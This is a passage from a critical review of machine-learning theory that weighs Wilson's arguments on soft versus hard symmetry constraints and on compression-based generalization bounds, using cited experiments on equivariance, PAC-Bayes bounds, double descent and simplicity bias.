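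Wilson reads the finding as support for soft biases and attributes it to the transformer's preference for compressible solutions. It shows that a network can learn a symmetry about as well as a standard convolutional network enforces it. But standard convolutional networks enforce the symmetry imperfectly, so matching them is a weak test. On handwritten digits rotated to every angle, a pretrained transformer misclassified 1.14 percent. It beat four of the six networks designed for rotation, but the best of those misclassified only 0.68 percent. The transformer's training digits also covered every angle, so the test did not require it to extend the symmetry to new rotations.

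Gruver and colleagues acknowledged that limit. They found that both kinds of network became less equivariant on images unlike their training data, and concluded that explicit constraints would keep "immense value" where a task requires exact symmetry and extrapolation, as with rotation invariance for molecules. Three years later, Wilson used molecules to illustrate how a soft bias could match a constraint, and called restriction biases unnecessary. His emphasis had shifted, although he still found it appealing to build in a constraint that was known to hold.

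### Rotations that the training data never contained

Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, tested extrapolation by training small networks to predict the motion of a simulated system from a limited range of orientations, then testing them on the others. In some versions the system was exactly symmetric under rotation, and in others he added a force along a fixed axis. His RPP adds a constrained network to a free one and penalizes the free network's output with strength β, which he treats as a way to adjust the model between fully constrained and fully free.

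| Two-dimensional system | Error on seen orientations, exact symmetry | Same, strongest fixed-axis force | Unseen error divided by seen error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | 0.0026 | 0.142 | 1.00 |
| RPP, β = 1 | 0.0009 | 0.036 | 1.3–1.7 |
| RPP, β = 0.0001 | about 0.001 | 0.0006 | 9.3–42.6 |
| Unconstrained | about 0.003 | about 0.003 | 34–45 |

The last column covers all strengths of the added force. The constrained network was equally accurate at every orientation, which a short proof guarantees when the system is symmetric. Every softer model did worse on unseen orientations than on seen ones. With exact symmetry and the weakest penalty, rotating the input could change the RPP's output by 12 percent more or less than it should. For the constrained network, the discrepancy was at most about two parts in ten million, which is rounding error. Wang concludes that the RPP is adjustable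 but involves a tradeoff.

That is right about exactness, but the ratios alone don't show which network had the lower error on unseen orientations. Multiplying the seen error by the ratio gives the approximate unseen error. With exact symmetry, this is 0.0012 to 0.0015 for the RPP with β = 1, compared with 0.0026 for the constrained network. With the strongest added force, it is about 0.05 to 0.06, compared with 0.142. The RPP with the strong preference therefore had lower error at new orientations in both cases, even though it did not treat all orientations alike. The RPP with the weak preference did much worse than the constrained network when the symmetry was exact, with an unseen error of roughly 0.01 to 0.04. In three dimensions with exact symmetry, the constrained network and the RPP with the stronger preference had the same seen error after rounding, so the constrained network did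 better on new rotations.

Wang's version also differs from the original in what it penalizes, which probably hurts extrapolation. Finzi and colleagues penalize the free weights in every layer, which limits their effect on any input. Wang penalizes the free network's output, presumably measured on the training data, which does not directly limit what that network does elsewhere. His results are therefore better evidence about soft constraints in general than about the 2021 method. They also show the risk of judging a soft model by a small measured error. As *Generator-Aligned Representation Interfaces for Diagnostic Soft Equivariance* (2026) points out, such a measurement describes only the data and transformations in the test.

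Another of Wang's experiments is relevant to Keith Duggar's worry that small violations could compound from step to step in robots. Wang compared a constrained network with an unconstrained one, but did not include an RPP. The unconstrained network's violation of the symmetry grew from 2.3 percent after one step to 37 percent after 16, while the constrained network's stayed at the level of rounding error. On familiar orientations, however, the prediction errors of both networks grew by a factor of more than 1,000. Other errors can therefore accumulate even when an exact constraint keeps the model from drifting away from the symmetry.

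### Hard constraints with more data and compute

These are small experiments, and many people expect large networks to learn symmetries from data. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, tested this with transformers that predict how rigid bodies interact. Equivariant models needed less data, though unconstrained models caught up if they trained for long enough on transformed copies of the examples. The equivariant models still did better at every compute budget tested.

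Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage of equivariant architectures over non-equivariant ones grows with scale. They trained networks on 34 million samples to predict the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms, widening each type of network until it filled the memory of a 40-gigabyte graphics processor. Error fell roughly as C^(−γ), where C is compute, and γ was larger for equivariant architectures. If two architectures had exponents 0.1 apart, each tenfold increase in compute would increase the ratio of their errors by 26 percent. Because equivariant layers often use hardware less efficiently, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also compared the architectures by training hours instead of arithmetic operations, and the advantage held.

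They also tried a soft alternative, using a loss to train an unconstrained network on randomly rotated molecules with the forces rotated to match. This did not seem to provide the same benefit as an equivariant architecture. They conclude that "we should not leave it to the model to discover" basic symmetries. This is the most serious evidence against Wilson's claim that restrictions are unnecessary, because it involves molecules, his own example, and a large dataset.

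It still doesn't isolate the effect of hard versus soft constraints, because the architectures differ in more than their symmetry. In one of them, γ also improved when the network used more detailed geometric features, which a tighter constraint cannot explain, since both versions were exactly equivariant. Training on rotated examples is also a weaker form of guidance than an RPP, which begins with a prior that favours symmetric weights. Neither scaling study reports results for an RPP. In a comparison at equal compute, an RPP would have to make up for the extra compute its second pathway uses. In the 2021 robot-prediction experiments, it took about 45 minutes to train, compared with 15 for the unconstrained network.

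## Why a flexible model with a simplicity bias can generalize

The symmetry experiments show that a preference can often replace a constraint, but they do not explain why a network that can fit pure noise should predict new data well. Wilson explains this with generalization bounds, which guarantee, with a stated probability, that error on new data will not exceed a computed value.

### A penalty on the solution instead of the space

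Some of the best-known bounds depend on everything a model could represent. One kind uses the VC dimension. Another uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best function in the space H can match random labels σᵢ of +1 and −1:

ℛ(H) = E[ max over h in H of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢh(xᵢ) ].

If a model can match any labels, the Rademacher complexity ℛ(H) is 1 and the bound is useless, regardless of which function training found. The only way to improve such a bound is to shrink the hypothesis space.

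The countable hypothesis bound depends on the solution itself. The modeller fixes a prior P(h) before seeing the data. For a single fixed hypothesis and an error between 0 and 1, the chance that the true error exceeds the training error by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²), where n is the number of examples. The theorem of Blumer and colleagues allowed every hypothesis an equal share of the accepted risk δ. Here each hypothesis gets the share P(h)δ, and the shares still add up to no more than δ. Setting exp(−2nt²) equal to P(h)δ and solving for t gives a bound that holds for all hypotheses at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

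R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

R(h) is the true error and R̂(h) the training error. If the prior gives every hypothesis in a finite space the same probability, ln(1/P(h)) equals ln|H|, which grows with the size of the space. With an uneven prior, a modeller can add any number of improbable solutions while barely changing ln(1/P(h)) for the probable ones.

Wilson bases his prior on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Each extra bit of program halves a solution's prior probability. Nobody can compute the shortest program in general, but any file that stores the model sets an upper limit on its length. For a file of C bits,

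ln(1/P(h)) ≤ C ln 2 + 2 ln C.

To evaluate the bound, you train a model, compress it, and measure the size of the file and the training error of the compressed version. With 50,000 examples and 95 percent confidence, the penalties are:

| Stored size of the solution | Amount added to training error |
|---|---|
| 8,000 bits | 0.24 |
| 100,000 bits | 0.83 |
| 32 million bits | 14.9 |

The last row describes a network with a million parameters, stored at 32 bits each. Its bound is above 1, which is uninformative because an error rate can never exceed 1. If the same network compresses to 8,000 bits without losing accuracy, the bound in the first row applies.

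PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from one solution to a distribution Q over solutions, bounding the average error of solutions drawn from Q. The term ln(1/P(h)) becomes KL(Q‖P), which measures how far Q is from the prior P. If 1,024 equally probable solutions work equally well, spreading Q evenly over them reduces the KL term by ten bits compared with choosing one, because no single solution has to be specified. If Q is the prior restricted to solutions that fit the training data perfectly, the KL term is −ln of the prior probability of such a fit, which connects these bounds to the marginal likelihood. In 2020 Wilson and Izmailov were less favourable towards PAC-Bayes bounds, because a compact prior can tighten the bounds, while they favoured models with broad support.

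### What the bounds have certified

To show how tight these bounds can be, Wilson cites a guarantee that a network with millions of parameters misclassifies at most 16.6 percent of CIFAR-10 images. The figure comes from Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*. They trained a network on 80 percent of the training images, built the prior around the result, and computed the bound on the other 20 percent. The best bound came from doing no further learning, so it amounts to a check on held-out images. The guarantee is valid but has nothing to do with simplicity, and Lotfi and colleagues argue that bounds of this type do not explain generalization.

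Using a prior fixed before seeing any images, Lotfi and colleagues obtained a best error bound of 58.2 percent, compared with the 90 percent error expected from guessing among ten classes. They trained the weights only within a random subspace of 3,500 dimensions, then rounded each coordinate to one of seven learned values. Storing these coordinates takes at most 3,500 × log₂ 7, or about 9,800 bits (1.2 kilobytes). When they shuffled the labels, no network that compressed to a small file could fit them, and the bound rose to 100 percent. The bound can therefore be used to distinguish real labels from random ones, while Rademacher complexity cannot.

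The same method also showed some benefit from a hard constraint. On rotated digits, a rotation-equivariant network compressed better than an ordinary network with the same number of parameters and had a better generalization bound, but this advantage disappeared on upright digits.

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, object that the bound's tightness comes mostly from its training-error term rather than its complexity term. The compressed network makes many training errors, and its training error rises towards its test error as the dataset grows, while the complexity term hardly changes. The bound may therefore reflect the quality of the compression more than the success of the original network. The flat complexity term is a weaker objection, since a fixed number of coordinates largely determines the file size. Zhang and Louis had more success with a PAC-Bayes bound based on the probability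 that random weights fit the training data, which correctly ranked three image datasets by difficulty. That result supports Wilson's emphasis on the prior, although the calculation replaces the network with a Gaussian process and so omits the features a real network learns.

Wilson's group has also produced bounds for language models, which predict the next token, a word or part of a word. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues studied the Pythia models, whose training data are public. They measured loss as the negative natural logarithm of the probability a model gives to the correct token, in units called nats. In their illustrative calculation, the bound adds about 1.8 nats to a training loss of around 2. A loss of 3.8 nats corresponds to a typical probability of 2 percent for the correct token, compared with 0.002 percent for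 a uniform guess among 50,000 tokens. The bounds improved with model size because rounding the parameters harmed larger models less and their loss varied less between tokens.

This is weaker evidence for a simplicity bias than it looks. The models had about 20 training tokens per parameter, so they had far fewer parameters than data points. The calculation also assigns every parameter the same number of bits, which gives all rounded models of one size the same prior probability, as in the classical theorem. A second calculation, closer to Wilson's idea, estimates the information in a trained model from how far and how quickly its loss fell during training. That estimate grew roughly with the square root of model size, while the amount of data grew in proportion to model size, so the information per token fell. At Pythia's scale, however, the resulting bounds were looser than those from the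 first calculation.

Finzi and colleagues concede that their argument "falls short of explaining why the complexity is low". All these bounds can guarantee that a compressible solution generalizes once training has found it, but none explains why training finds that solution rather than another that fits the data.

### Perfect fits to noisy data

Wilson mostly uses "benign overfitting" to describe a model that can fit pure noise but still generalizes when the data have structure. One example is his order-150 polynomial with a rising penalty and a tiny assumed noise level, which passes exactly through random points but fits a sensible curve to orderly ones. Another is the Gaussian process that memorized random CIFAR-10 labels. The countable hypothesis bound handles both structured data and noise well, since orderly data allow a short description and random labels do not.

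The harder case is a model that fits a mixture of signal and noise perfectly and still predicts well. If the labels are yes or no and a random 10 percent are wrong, a model that reproduces every label must also encode which ones are wrong, which takes at least 0.47 bits per label. For 50,000 labels, that is about 23,000 bits and a penalty of 0.40. More data does not reduce this penalty, because the number of bits grows as fast as the number of examples. The bound therefore never falls below 40 percent, even if the model's real error is close to the unavoidable 10 percent. A simpler model that ignores the wrong labels has a training error of 10 percent and a penalty that shrinks towards zero as the data grows. The bound is therefore lowest for the model that does not fit the noise, which agrees with the traditional advice.

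In double descent, test error first falls as parameters increase, then rises until the model can just fit the training data, and then falls again. Wilson traces reports of the effect back to 1989 and reproduces it with linear regression. Two data points are enough to show the mechanism. The first has features (1, 1) and output 0, and the second has features (1, 1.1) and output 1. A linear model with two weights has only one exact fit, (−10, 10). These large weights amplify noise, so an error of 0.1 in the second output moves each of them by 1. If we add a third feature, equal to 0 at the first point and 1 at the second, the weights (0, 0, 1) also fit exactly, and the exact fit with the smallest weights is close to them. The same error of 0.1 then changes no weight by more than about 0.1.

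The extra parameter helps only if the learner picks a small solution from the infinitely many that fit. In linear regression, gradient descent started from zero does this. The preference here comes from the training method, which fits poorly with Wilson's view that the optimizer matters little in deep learning. Wilson also says PAC-Bayes bounds can track double descent. Lotfi and colleagues reproduced the curve, but only "under select conditions", and they expected the bound to worsen again for even wider networks.

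### Whether larger networks prefer simpler solutions

Wilson goes further and claims that extra parameters strengthen the simplicity bias, to the point that a larger model takes less total memory to store after training. Part of his evidence is a 2020 study with Maddox and Benton of effective dimensionality,

N_eff = Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + α).

Each λᵢ measures how sharply the loss curves in one direction around the trained weights, and α sets how large a curvature counts as sharp. With α = 1 and curvatures of 100, 10 and 0.01, the effective dimensionality N_eff is 1.9, so the data determine about two of the three parameters. Larger networks had a lower effective dimensionality after training. Flat solutions should compress well because their loosely determined parameters can be stored with low precision. But curvature depends on how the model is parameterized. Measuring a parameter in units ten times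 as large multiplies its curvature by 100 without changing the function. Wilson accepts this and treats effective dimensionality as a source of intuition.

However, when Lotfi and colleagues measured storage directly, they found that widening a convolutional network slowly increased its compressed size, even though the wider network compressed by a larger factor. The best generalization bound came from a network with only slightly more parameters than training examples. Wilson cites their paper for the claim that recent bounds can tighten as models grow, but its appendix reports weaker bounds for larger models. Lotfi and colleagues suggest that better compression might reverse this result. The estimated information in the Pythia models also rose with size, although the larger models had seen more data and the estimate per token fell.

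The proposed mechanism is that flat solutions occupy far more volume in parameter space than sharp ones. If each of ten parameters can vary ten times as much around a flat solution as around a sharp one, the flat solution occupies 10¹⁰ times the volume. Adding parameters can multiply this advantage, so even a random search would usually find a flat solution. Wilson cites Chiang and colleagues, who drew random weights until the training loss was low and found that the resulting networks generalized competitively with ordinarily trained ones. He also cites Geiping and colleagues, who trained large networks without the random sampling of examples used in stochastic gradient descent and found that they performed nearly as well.

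These experiments support different conclusions. Removing the randomness from training still leaves any bias gradient descent has. Drawing solutions at random removes the optimizer's influence altogether, but it works only on small problems. If good solutions occupy a fraction 2⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰ of the prior, finding one takes about 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ draws, so this method cannot test the networks whose success most needs explaining.

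A proof can go where sampling cannot. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a network of width W and depth D whose weights come at random from all those, within fixed limits, that fit the training data. Suppose a much smaller network, of width w and depth d, closely approximates the true function. There are very many ways to build the small network into the large one, so together they fill a large share of the volume. With high probability, the chance of a wrong prediction is then at most of order

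wdWD/n,

apart from logarithmic factors. For W = 1,000, D = 10, w = 10 and d = 2, the numerator is 200,000, although the large network has about 10 million weights.

This is good support for the claim that generalization doesn't require a clever optimizer. It doesn't show that larger networks have a stronger bias, since doubling the width doubles the bound. It also doesn't show that overfitting is harmless. If a fraction ε of the labels is corrupt, the error bound for deep enough networks is of order Wε, which also grows with width.

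### Which simplicity, and for which data

The no free lunch theorems pose a problem for any preference among solutions. Averaged over every possible labelling of the inputs, all learners do equally well on unseen cases, because for each labelling that makes a prediction right there is another that makes it wrong. In a 2024 paper with Goldblum and others, Wilson answered that real data and neural networks both tend towards low Kolmogorov complexity, whereas the theorems weight all labellings equally. The claim about data has strong support. Given the images, Lotfi and colleagues compressed the CIFAR-10 training labels from 20.3 kilobytes to 8.6. Fewer than one in 2⁹⁵⁰⁰⁰ random labellings would compress that far.

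In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) reply to Wilson and others who explain deep learning by simplicity. They argue that classical theory proves a connection between small model classes and generalization, but that no theorem shows individually simple models generalize better. An individual model's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it. The countable hypothesis bound is not a counterexample, because it holds for any prior. A language could give short names to very complicated functions, and if one of them fitted the data, the bound would give it just as good a guarantee as a simple function. The guarantee is good only if the prior matches the data, and Sterkenburg and colleagues are right that calling the prior "simple" does not establish that match. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) makes a related point, treating any predictor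 as having some simplicity bias under a suitable measure of description length.

Wilson argues that the choice of language hardly matters, because a compiler can translate between two programming languages, so Kolmogorov complexities differ by at most the compiler's length. He puts that length at kilobytes, compared with terabytes of data. This argument works for a large language model, but the CIFAR-10 bound depends on a file of 1.2 kilobytes. A two-kilobyte compiler would raise the penalty in the simple formula from 0.26 to 0.43, so on small datasets the choice of language is a substantial assumption. It can still be reasonable, and Sterkenburg and colleagues suggest that people may help make it true by collecting and organizing data in ways that leave simple patterns to find.

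Experiments can also test whether the usual bias of neural networks suits a task. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) varied this bias by changing the activation function, the nonlinear step at each unit. The common choice, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero and favours functions that change gradually. Teney and colleagues instead learned an activation for each task, made of straight segments between about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a network with the activation fixed. An outer loop then adjusted the points to improve performance on held-out data, starting each round with new weights and a new split of the data. They measured complexity by adding up the rises and falls in a network's output along straight lines between training examples.

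On image classification, the learned activations gave almost no benefit, and those that started from a ReLU ended up close to a smooth variant already in wide use. On 16 tabular datasets, ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, but networks with learned activations did as well as the trees. The best level of complexity varied between datasets. The largest difference came on 22 algorithmic tasks, such as addition modulo a fixed number, where one activation learned across all the tasks reached an average accuracy of 61.5 percent, against 19.9 percent for ReLUs. The learned activation had an advantage because it was tuned on those same tasks, but tuning alone probably doesn't explain such a large difference.

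Another test shows that a simple solution can be the wrong one. Teney and colleagues joined handwritten digits to CIFAR-10 photographs so that each half predicted the label during training. A ReLU network learned the digits and did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. With an activation function learned for the purpose, the network relied more on the photographs, but it was still less accurate on them than a network trained on photographs alone.

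Modular addition is the most awkward case for Wilson. A one-line program can compute it, so its Kolmogorov complexity is tiny, but its output jumps as the inputs change. ReLU networks did badly on it because they are biased toward functions that change gradually, not toward short programs. The two biases may favour the same functions on photographs, but the general claim that neural networks favour low Kolmogorov complexity needs qualifying. The networks tested were small, and Teney and colleagues agree that the usual bias works well on average. They also report that width changes a network's capacity but not its inductive bias, which contradicts Wilson's claim about scale, though they measure complexity by variation in the output and he measures it by compressed size. Their remedy is a different activation function, which is still a soft bias.
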